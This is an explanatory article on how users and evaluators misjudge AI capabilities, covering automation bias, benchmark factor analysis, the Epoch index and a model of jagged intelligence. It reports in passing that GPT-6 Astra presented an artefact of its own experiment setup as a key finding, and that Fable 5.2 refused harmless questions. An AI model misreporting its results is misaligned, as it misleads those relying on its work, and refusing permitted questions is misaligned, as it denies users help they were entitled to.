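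Whether trust spreads from one task to another may depend on how many separate agents people think they are using. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, by hand or with a voice assistant. Some students had a single assistant, with one name and voice, for all four rooms, and others had a different assistant for each room. The automation always worked in the first half of the experiment, but in the second half it worked only 60 percent of the time in one room. Students with a single assistant changed their trust ratings for all four rooms, while students with four assistants lowered theirs only for the room with the fault.

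This is one small experiment with low stakes, and its result is a little surprising because, in earlier work that Lopez and colleagues describe, people did not trust drones separately even when the drones had different colours, sizes and wing shapes. But it fits Biswas and colleagues' finding that people carry beliefs about one AI assistant from task to task. A general-purpose model uses one name and one style for law, arithmetic and travel advice, so it resembles the single assistant more than the four.

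Students in both of Lopez and colleagues' groups reduced their use of the automation only in the room where it failed. Those with a single assistant rated the other rooms differently but kept using the assistant there, so a survey of their trust would have predicted their behaviour poorly.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

The aids in those experiments gave simple alerts or carried out simple commands, whereas a language model can give several paragraphs of reasons for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, tested how doctors respond to such advice.

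The trial involved 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, they diagnosed six invented patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). All the suggestions were sound for half of the physicians, but for the others the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients. About 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

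Physicians given sound AI advice scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. Flawed advice also lowered the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses by 18.3 percentage points.

The average difference of 11.6 points probably understates the effect of a wrong suggestion. If the two groups did equally well on the three patients for whom both received sound advice, the difference on the other three would have been about 23 points. If we also assume that physicians who didn't consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the difference among those who did would have been about 33 points.

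AI-Rx attributes the lower score to AI exposure, but both groups had ChatGPT, and the trial compared bad advice with good advice. Some of the difference may therefore come from sound suggestions helping one group, rather than wrong suggestions harming the other. The consultant experiment did include a group without AI, and it found that professionals with a misleading AI can do worse than those with none.

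The newsletter also takes the result as a sign that AI training does not protect doctors. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how they would have done without it, but it does show that they were still prone to error after 20 hours of training. The same research group has since run a second randomised trial on ways to reduce the problem, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026).

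The trial differs from ordinary use of a good model because half of the suggestions were wrong for one group. An attentive physician might have noticed an error or two and become suspicious of the rest. In a clinic where the model is wrong on one patient in 50, nothing would prompt that suspicion, and physicians might miss a larger share of the errors. But errors would also be rarer, so the total harm could still be much lower.

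The good and bad suggestions all came from the same assistant and were all about diagnosis, so the physicians also did not have to judge an untested skill by a tested one. Knowing that a model is good at diagnosis would not have helped them reject the bad suggestions.

### How halo error and automation bias compound

A model's mistake does harm at work only if somebody gives the model the task and then nobody catches the mistake. Halo error makes people more likely to give a model tasks it does badly, and automation bias makes them less likely to catch the result. The number of mistakes that get through is therefore a product:

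$$\text{mistakes} = N \times g \times q \times (1 - c)$$

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *g* the share that people give to the model, *q* the share of those that it gets wrong, and *c* the share of its mistakes that people catch.

Take 100 tasks of a kind that a model gets wrong 60 percent of the time. A careful user who has a fair idea of this gives it 20 of them and catches 80 percent of its mistakes, so about 2 get through. If the user overrates the model and gives it 80 tasks, but still catches 80 percent of the mistakes, about 10 get through. The number is also about 10 if the user gives it only 20 tasks but catches just 20 percent of the mistakes. With both problems together, about 38 get through, four times as many as with either alone. (These figures are illustrations, and they leave out the mistakes people make on the tasks they keep.)

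The people who give a model too many tasks beyond its competence are likely to be the same people who miss its mistakes. Someone who believes that a model is good at contract law has reason both to give it a contract and not to read the result closely. An organisation that estimates its risk from averages can therefore underestimate it. Suppose that the model makes a mistake in 60 percent of the tasks it is given. Half of the staff give it 20 percent of their tasks and miss 20 percent of its mistakes, while the other half give it 80 percent and miss 80 percent. Both averages are 50 percent, so the organisation would expect 15 missed mistakes for every 100 tasks. The true number is about 20, because the people who delegate most also check least.

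Having one person assign a task to an AI and another review the work would help only if the reviewer forms an independent opinion of the model. A manager who assigns a task to an AI because it "is brilliant at this sort of thing" may pass that opinion on to the reviewer.

Checking that a recommendation was clear and sensible would have caught few of the consultants' mistakes, because recommendations written with AI were clear and persuasive whether or not they were right. To find the mistakes, a reviewer had to go back to the interview notes, which takes almost as long as doing the analysis. A reviewer who thinks the model is good at analysis will rarely consider that worthwhile.

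A user who has seen a model fail badly at one task will probably distrust the whole system, giving it fewer tasks of other kinds and checking the results more closely. Fewer mistakes get through, but the user also wastes time on work the model does well. In the experiments that Lopez and colleagues review, people who distrusted the whole system checked its reliable parts more, responded more slowly and performed worse.

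Separate experiments support the claims that people delegate too much to AI and that they check its work too little. Dreyfuss and Raux let people decide which mathematics problems to give an AI, but gave them no opportunity to check its answers. The consultants, recruiters and physicians could check as much as they liked, but the researchers had chosen their tasks. None of these experiments tested whether the same people do both, though it is likely.

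## How well do tested skills predict untested ones in AI models?

Scores on different skills are, on the whole, closely correlated across AI models, perhaps more closely than the idea of a jagged profile suggests. The correlation seems weaker among the few leading models that most people choose between, and even a strong correlation doesn't determine a model's score on an untested skill. For example, a consultant who had seen GPT-4 write a good press release might have wrongly expected it to analyse a company's brands well. One wrong guess doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was bad. To judge the reasoning, researchers have to compare scores across many models and skills.

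### The general factor

The usual tool for finding such patterns is factor analysis, which grew out of Spearman's work on school marks. Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. If the correlations are all positive, a single hidden quantity, the *general factor*, may account for much of them. In the simplest version, the standardised score of model *i* on test *j* is

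$$z_{ij} = \ell_j\,g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *g* is the model's general ability, the loading *ℓ* is how strongly the test reflects that ability, and *e* is whatever is specific to that model on that test. If the *e* terms are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. For example, if the pairwise correlations among three tests are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the loadings are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance that the general factor explains, so the shares here are 81, 64 and 49 percent. Researchers usually report the average, which here is about 65 percent.

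An early study, *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023), analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variance in their scores. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) also found a strong general factor in 591 models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so these samples contain less independent evidence than their size suggests.

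Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied about 100 models. One dimension explained nearly 80 percent of the variance in the models' benchmark scores, and three explained about 97 percent. The researchers could also predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, taking actions over several steps, from ordinary benchmarks that didn't test this. This is some of the best early evidence that evaluators can infer an untested skill from tested ones.

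*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) gives less support to a single factor. It analysed 29 models' results on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. This result is partly compatible with the single-factor findings, because three factors can be correlated with one another. But all these studies predate the models of late 2024 onwards that developers trained to reason at length before answering.

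A high average can also hide an exception. If a general factor explains 80 percent of the variance across ten tests, it could explain about 89 percent in nine of them and none in the tenth. An evaluator who relied on the average would be badly wrong about the tenth skill.

The correlations also depend on which models are included. Suppose each test score is a model's general ability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 3, two such tests correlate at 0.9. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of only 1, the same two tests correlate at 0.5. A study that includes everything from tiny models to the best ones can therefore make skills look more closely linked than they are among the best models.

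### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a single score for each model based on this general dimension. Its index works because benchmark scores correlate highly even across different domains, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The method resembles the single-ability version of item response theory, with whole benchmarks in place of questions. It assumes that model *m* scores

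$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

on benchmark *b*, where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models need not have taken the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap to link them.

The scale is arbitrary. Epoch originally set it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 by November 2026.

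The formula can predict a model's score on a benchmark it has never taken, provided other models have taken it. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a *k* of 0.1. A model with a capability of 174 should score about 80 percent, and one at 164 about 60 percent. On a benchmark of difficulty 180, the same two models should score about 35 and 17 percent. (The two benchmarks are invented.)

Differences of a point or two on the index mean little. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, two points behind GPT-6 Astra, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Some of the data are also inconsistent, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, combines Epoch's own tests with results from outside testers, who generally did not run every model with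 the same supporting software. Epoch has since changed its statistical method to get better-justified margins of error, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) explains.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham found that the most important dimension after general capability mainly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. Claude models were better at agentic tasks than their general level would suggest, and worse at mathematics and tasks involving images.

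This remainder helps with prediction because a developer's models can keep the same strengths and weaknesses from one version to the next. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a different benchmark of 206 work tasks. The new model came first overall but was again weak at software engineering. Someone who knew the earlier model's profile could have predicted this weakness better than someone who knew only the new model's overall score.

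### Two explanations for the correlations

Epoch AI considers two reasons why benchmark scores might rise together. Models may have an underlying general capability, comparable to IQ in people. Or AI companies may work on each domain separately, for example by obtaining training data for it, and make sure that every new model improves in most domains.

The two explanations lead to different predictions about untested skills. A general capability should help with a task that no developer had thought about. If companies improve one domain at a time, scores could correlate just as highly among the domains they work on, but a high score would be little evidence about a skill they had ignored. Evaluators can't easily tell which explanation is right from benchmark scores alone, because developers tend to work on skills that somebody measures.

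Better evidence comes from tasks that developers probably did not train for. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game it has not disclosed, and models have improved at them. In its MirrorCode benchmark, models write large programs from scratch, and they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that models' skills extend somewhat beyond their training data.

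But Epoch AI is much less sure how far training carries over to tasks where, unlike in puzzles and programming, success is hard to check. Mineault and colleagues, who trace models' weaknesses to gaps in the training data, argue that people's intuitions about how AI generalises between tasks are "dramatically off the mark". The puzzle results are consistent with their argument, because games and programming both have plenty of data on similar problems.

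### Why a high correlation doesn't give the level

A model can be much worse at one skill than another even when scores on the two are perfectly correlated across models. Suppose three models score 60, 75 and 90 percent on a test of summarising documents and 20, 30 and 40 percent on a test of finding errors in them. The correlation is exactly 1, because each 15-point rise on the first test comes with a 10-point rise on the second. But someone who expected the best model to score 90 percent on both tests would overestimate its score for finding errors by 50 points.

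The correct prediction uses the averages and the spread of both sets of scores. With *r* for the correlation and *s* for the standard deviations, it is

$$\hat{y} = \bar{y} + r\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}\,(x - \bar{x})$$

In this example, the averages are 75 on the summaries and 30 on the errors, and a difference of 15 points on the summaries goes with a difference of 10 on the errors. A fourth model that scored 84 on the summaries should therefore score about 36 on the errors. You can't calculate this from the fourth model's score alone, without other models' scores on both tests.

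The correlation formula given earlier for halo error avoids this problem by using standard units, which measure each score against the average for its own test. Users rarely think in those units. When they read that a model scored 90 percent, they are likely to assume it is right nine times in ten at similar work.

An evaluator can correctly predict that the best model at one task will also be the best at another, yet badly overestimate how well it will do the second task. The ranking may be enough for someone choosing between models, but a user deciding whether to check the model's work needs to know how often it fails.

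### Easy questions and repeated attempts

A benchmark by researchers at Google shows both how well one skill can predict another and how far off the predicted skill level can be. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. A variant might use different names or a different arrangement of the same kind of picture.

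The researchers had every model answer each question six times without tools. They used the answers to calculate how often a model is right on a single try. To measure consistency, they also calculated the chance that it answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

The top five models got 96 to 98 percent of single tries right, but averaged 86 percent on consistency. Each could solve at least one question in every family. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, at 92 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74 percent.

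Some fall is inevitable, because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on a single try. If every answer independently had that chance of being right, all 16 would be right only about 70 percent of the time. The model did better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

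A user who asks the same question twice and gets the same answer may therefore be seeing a repeated mistake. Asking a variant of the question can help reveal it. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the families with any errors had them on only one question, and the model got the other three right every time.

A model's failure on one question was also only a weak sign that it would fail the variants. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 80.5 percent, close to the 77.4 percent it would have had if failures on the four questions had been unrelated. Its success on three versions of a question thus did little to predict its result on the fourth. Other models' results on the same variant were more informative. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three questions together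 accounted for 11.

About 73 percent of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, but a second AI judge attributed nearly the same share to misperception. Images appeared in 58 percent of the questions, so the high share partly reflects the choice of questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in models, using 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

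### What the category scores predict

Kelly and colleagues give separate consistency scores for mathematics and algorithms, for vision, and for spatial and positional questions, many of which also use images. Readers can use those scores to calculate how well each of the other two categories predicts vision.

| | Predicting vision from mathematics | Predicting vision from spatial questions |
|---|---|---|
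| Correlation, all 18 models | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Correlation, nine best models | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Average error if the vision score is assumed to be the same | 27 points | 6 points |
| Average error using the best straight line | 10 points | 4 points |

Mathematics scores predict vision scores fairly well across all the models, so an evaluator would usually be right to take a good mathematics score as a favourable sign for vision. But all 18 models did worse at vision than at mathematics, so an evaluator who expected equal scores would have overestimated their vision scores by 27 points on average. Predicting from the best-fitting straight line reduces the average error to about 10 points, though this slightly understates the method's error because the line was fitted to the same 18 models.

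Predictions that are off by 10 points on average can still be far off in individual cases. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen both scored 93.3 percent in mathematics, but in vision GPT-6.1 Sol scored 68 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 48 percent.

Spatial questions are a much better predictor, presumably because both categories depend on seeing an image accurately. The correlations are lower among the nine best models, as expected given their narrower range of ability, but nine models are too few to show much about the size of the drop. Even if we treat the models as independent, the 0.73 correlation for mathematics is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Several of the nine come from the same developer, so the evidence is weaker still.

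Human projection would have misled an evaluator on this benchmark, because models tended to do worse in the subcategories where people did better. Across 19 of its subcategories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

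That correlation probably exaggerates the contrast for ordinary tasks. The researchers started from examples of AI mistakes on social media and kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. They also dropped questions that fewer than three of four people could solve, though the correlation uses results from before that step. Their benchmark can show that models still fail some easy questions, but not how common those failures are.

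The choice of trial models may also have affected the ranking. By the time the researchers wrote the variants, their panel had three Claude models, three Gemini models and only one OpenAI model. Questions that Claude and Gemini models get wrong were therefore more likely to be included, which may explain part of OpenAI's lead.

### From the index to real work

In November 2026 Epoch tested models on tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. The staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to each other's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met those standards, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on Epoch's index. An index can rank models correctly without showing whether their work is good enough to use.

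Models at the top of the index can also differ widely on a particular kind of task. On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19 points higher than Fable 5.2 on consistency. About 3 of those points came from Fable refusing harmless questions or running out of space before it answered. The gap was widest in vision, at 28 points, which fits Burnham's finding a year earlier that Claude models were weaker with images than their general level would suggest.

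The index predicted performance better in an earlier, October round of Epoch's work study. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had similar index scores, both averaged 65 percent.

That round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart, so one or two results can shift an average a good deal. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 6 points. Two models with equal averages could then still differ by as much as 10 points over a larger set of similar tasks. The graders also all came from one organisation with its own taste in charts and research, so graders from another organisation might have scored the models differently.

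A score of 65 percent in Epoch's study means that the work met 65 percent of the points on which the staff would judge a colleague's work, not that 65 percent of the tasks were finished to an acceptable standard. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined parts, such as coding and data analysis, than on parts that needed judgement. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their limit on text so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities.

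Benchmarks measure well the kind of coding needed for such an experiment. Noticing that the result is an artefact is a different skill, and an evaluator who had seen only the coding scores might have assumed that a model able to write the code would also notice the artefact.

Epoch's task set also changes as models improve. Its staff dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and they now partly automate that step in their own work. Dropping such tasks makes the remaining set a good test of what models still can't do, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

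### Profiles built from task demands

An evaluator can ask what each task requires instead of guessing from one task to another. Zhou and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. In their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a language model rates every question on 18 scales, following written descriptions of each level. Most scales run from 0 to 5 or more. They cover abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, knowledge of fields such as natural science, and features such as how unusual the question is.

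The researchers then measure how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. Success normally falls as demand rises, and they define the model's ability on each scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. The resulting profile of abilities uses the same units as the demands, so they can compare it directly with the demands of a new task.

An example shows why this can work better than an overall score. Suppose a model's ability is level 5 in language and level 2 in spatial reasoning. It succeeds 88 percent of the time when a demand is one level below its ability, and 12 percent when the demand is one level above. One task, such as summarising a meeting, requires level 4 in language and level 1 in spatial reasoning. Another, such as explaining how to assemble a shelf, requires level 4 in language and level 3 in spatial reasoning. If the model must meet both demands, and its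 chances of meeting each are independent, it will succeed at the first task about 77 percent of the time and at the second about 11 percent, though both might look like ordinary writing jobs to a user.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and to 15 models. They trained a simple program to predict from the 18 ratings whether a given model would answer a given question correctly. It did better than programs that used the question's text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen in training. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, put its accuracy at about 88 percent for models including GPT-4o. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because always predicting success for a model that is right 80 percent of the time would be 80 percent accurate.

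The method can predict failures only if the scales measure what causes them. The four questions in each family in Humanity's First Exam have the same logic and should be about equally difficult, so they would probably get nearly the same ratings on any such scales. Yet models often failed exactly one of the four. ADeLe's questions were also text only, while most of the errors on Humanity's First Exam involved images.

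The ratings also rest on a human idea of difficulty, even though a language model assigns them. Bhatia's network failed on a nearly solved sliding puzzle, which a rater would surely score as needing little planning. The scale for unusual questions might have revealed the problem, but only if the rater knew that such boards were almost absent from the training data.

### When the prediction holds

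An evaluator can trust a prediction most when the two tasks make similar demands and many comparable models have been tested on both. In the table above, predicting vision from spatial questions instead of mathematics reduced the average error from 10 points to 4. Evaluators need the other models' results to learn the usual difference in level between the two tasks, because testing on the first task alone can't reveal it.

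Comparable models need to be similar in how people use them as well as in how good they are. Many models now have a setting for how much they reason before answering. At the high setting, Gemini 4 Carbon had a consistency score of 97.5 percent in mathematics and 69.9 percent in vision, according to Kelly and colleagues. At the low setting, it scored 55.1 percent in mathematics and 66.8 percent in vision. An evaluator who tested the model at only one setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which skill was stronger at the other.

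A new training method could change the relation between skills in a similar way. If extra reasoning adds 42 points in mathematics and 3 in vision within a single model, then training models to reason better may well improve mathematics and leave vision unchanged. A straight line fitted to older models would then predict too much improvement in vision. Evaluators would have to refit the line using models trained with the new method, but when the first such model comes out, there are no earlier ones to use.

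Predictions also weaken when a company aims its training at the tests. Epoch AI describes "benchmaxxing", in which developers prioritize high benchmark scores over the skills the benchmarks are supposed to measure. It suggests that developers with fewer resources might concentrate on a few central domains, such as coding, and neglect many other economically important ones. Their models could match leading models on the index but fall further behind on skills the index leaves out.

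Performance on new kinds of task is even harder to predict, because there may be no scores from any model on anything similar. The undisclosed game shows that success can extend to a task that developers probably never trained for. But running a business for a year or judging whether a research finding is an artefact is much less like a typical benchmark than a game puzzle is, so even a very high score on the index supports only a rough guess about such work.

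## Why can an average score hide the gaps that users meet?

An average score can be accurate for the questions on a test and still understate how often users will see a model fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes one way this can happen. His mathematics is sound, but his main result requires benchmark questions to be chosen in a particular way, and he has no data to show that they are.

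### The bridge

Gans compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI can do, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to guess from the nearest things it has learned. Longer planks sag more, meaning that the AI's guesses are less reliable where the tasks it can do are further apart.

Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. An engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person walking across covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so their average span, weighted by distance walked, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. If they consider an average of up to 6 metres safe, they would wrongly decide to cross based on the engineer's figure.

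Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. It also explains why people wait longer for buses than the average interval suggests, since someone who arrives at a random time is more likely to do so during a long interval than a short one.

### Known points on a line

In the mathematical version, Gans places tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer to each task is a number that changes along the line in small random steps (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring tasks have similar answers but distant ones may not. The AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points, averaging λ per unit of length. It estimates the answers between two neighbouring points by drawing a straight line from one to the other, which gives the best estimate it can make.

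In a gap of length *X*, a task at distance *s* from one end has an expected squared error of *s*(*X* − *s*)/*X*. This is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. The average over the gap is

$$\frac{1}{X}\int_0^X \frac{s(X-s)}{X}\,ds = \frac{X}{6}$$

The average gap is 1/λ long, but the gap around a random task is 2/λ long on average. Because the points are scattered at random, the nearest point on each side of the task is 1/λ away on average, wherever the task is.

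The factor is two because the gaps are scattered at random. For any other arrangement, the factor is 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their average. The bridge's spans average 5 metres with a standard deviation of 3, so the factor is 1.36, which gives the walker's 6.8 metres (5 × 1.36). With perfectly even spans, the factor is 1 and the paradox disappears.

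### When a user should adopt the AI

Gans gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and doing without the AI a value of 0. An answer with expected squared error σ² has a value of 1 − σ²/*q*, where *q* is the expected squared error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. The more harm mistakes do, or the harder they are to check, the smaller *q* is.

A "blind" user knows the AI's average error but can't tell which tasks fall in long gaps, so they must use it for everything or for nothing. Their average error is one sixth of 2/λ, so they should adopt the AI only if

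$$q \ge \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

With two known points per unit of length, for example, the average error is 1/6, but a benchmark with one random test in each gap would give an estimate of 1/12. Anyone whose limit for average error lies between those two figures would adopt the AI because of the benchmark and be worse off. Gans suggests that this is why some organisations buy AI for its strong benchmark results and their staff then lose trust in it.

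### More knowledge and better information

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80 percent of the distance on the long ones. Likewise, when randomly scattered points become denser, all the gaps tend to shrink in proportion, so the factor of two remains. Gans thinks this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

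His own formulas suggest that such failures should soon become rare. The table shows their results at different densities of known points. "Break-even" is the density at which a blind user is indifferent between using the AI and not using it.

| Density of known points | Tasks where the AI isn't worth using | Value per task to a blind user | Value per task to a user who sees the expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
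| Half of break-even | 65% | 0 | 0.18 |
| Break-even | 38% | 0 | 0.34 |
| Twice break-even | 12% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Four times break-even | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the density quadruples from break-even, the share of tasks where the AI does more harm than good falls from 38 percent to 1 percent. Failures would remain common only if people brought riskier tasks as the AI improved, or if the new knowledge didn't cover some regions. Gans mentions the second possibility but leaves it out of his main model.

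The last column is for a user who can see the expected error on each task and uses the AI only when that error is low enough. At break-even, this information is worth about a third of a perfect answer per task, even though the AI is no better. It is worth most when the AI is almost good enough for blind use, and almost nothing once the AI is very good. Real systems may not come close to providing such accurate error estimates. Bhatia's puzzle network, for instance, assigned high confidence to its wrong moves.

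Where a developer adds knowledge also matters. A new pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span would reduce the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while one in the middle of each 2-metre span would reduce it only to 6.6. The engineer's average would fall to 3.3 metres either way, so a developer judged on that average would have no reason to fix the long spans first. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about benchmarks that weight every question equally. In its mathematical model, the best weights depend on how much society values an improvement, how easily training can produce it, and how noisy the results are.

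### Learning where the AI is reliable

Users who can't see the expected error can try to learn from experience. Gans assumes that they expect similar tasks to have similar reliability, and that they always test the AI on the task they are least sure about. Let *m* be their uncertainty about that task after *t* tests, *v* the noise in one test, and γ the most that *t* tests could reveal about the AI's reliability across all tasks. Once *m* has fallen to the level of the noise, after *t*₀ tests, Gans proves that

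$$m_t \le \frac{4v\,\gamma_t}{t - t_0}$$

When tasks can differ in more ways, γ grows faster and this limit falls more slowly. In one standard model of a rough map of reliability, halving the limit takes about 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in one way, and about 64 times as many if they differ in five.

Gans calls this a "speed limit on mastery", but the inequality sets an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, which means a systematic tester learns at least this fast and may learn faster. A simpler argument better explains why learning is slow. If tasks differ in only one respect and each test covers a tenth of the range, users need at least 10 tests to cover all of it. If tasks differ in five respects and each test covers a tenth of the range in each, they need at least 100,000.

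Most people don't test an AI systematically, and they avoid tasks they expect it to fail. If a new version becomes good at those tasks, they may never find out. Gans calls this the abstention trap and proves that such users get no benefit from the improvement until they try something outside the area they know.

There is some evidence that users improve with practice. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude from the transcripts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the difference in success at about 4 percentage points, after adjustment for task, model, type of use and country. This is consistent with slow learning, but people who got good results early on may have been more likely to keep using Claude. If users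 did learn, they may have learned to write better prompts, not which tasks to avoid.

### Do benchmarks weight the gaps equally?

The user's average error is twice the benchmark's only if the benchmark tests every gap equally often. An engineer who tested random points along the bridge would make 80 percent of the tests on long spans and get the walker's average of 6.8 metres. Gans accepts this, and recommends drawing test questions from the tasks that users bring. The average would then be right, but users still wouldn't know which tasks the AI will fail, which is why the blind user in the table loses out despite knowing the correct average.

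Real benchmarks fall somewhere in between. Gans treats each of their subjects or task types as one gap. BIG-bench, for example, gives its 204 tasks equal weight. But a subject such as law contains many gaps between things an AI knows, and questions chosen at random from it would land in the long gaps more often, just as users' tasks do.

An average that weights subjects equally can overstate or understate the error rate a user sees. Suppose an AI gets 2 percent of coding tasks and 20 percent of legal tasks wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would give an error rate of 11 percent. A software company whose tasks are 80 percent coding and 20 percent legal would see 5.6 percent, and a law firm with the reverse mix would see 16.4 percent.

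In another version of the paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans states more generally that an organisation does worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when it mostly uses the AI for tasks the AI handles worst. This claim is more convincing, but it no longer predicts that users in general will be disappointed. Developers have good reason to train their models for popular tasks, which would make users' experience better than an equally weighted average suggests. People also choose tasks according to what they believe a model can do, and those beliefs may be right or wrong. Benchmarks built around models' mistakes, such as the one by Kelly and colleagues, can exaggerate how often models fail.

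Several studies suggest that benchmark questions are a poor sample of people's work. Haupt and colleagues labelled questions from OLMES, a collection that includes MMLU, by the work activities they draw on, and compared the labels with a survey of 1,500 workers. Very few of the questions involved activities where workers wanted AI to improve. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work* reports that none of the agent benchmarks it compared covered even half of all work activities. According to *Harder Than the Task* (2026), leading benchmarks almost never involve working with colleagues, and an average over tasks done under very different conditions can hide consistent weaknesses.

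These studies show that benchmark tasks differ from the tasks people do at work, but not that models do worse on the work that benchmarks leave out. To find out whether they do, researchers would need the error rate for each type of task and its share of use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides data on use from a nationally representative survey of the tasks workers do with AI. This survey should reflect the whole workforce better than one company's chat logs, which cover only its own users.

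### The line, the random points and the honest guesses

Placing tasks on a line is a big simplification, because real tasks differ in many ways at once. Gans argues that the paradox still holds in more dimensions. Gaps then become cells, each containing all the tasks closer to one known point than to any other, and a random task is more likely to fall in a large cell. But when points are scattered at random, almost all cells get closer to the same volume as dimensions are added, a result that *On the shape of the typical Poisson-Voronoi cell in high dimensions* (2025) credits to Alishahi and Sharifitabar. Users are then no longer overexposed to large cells.

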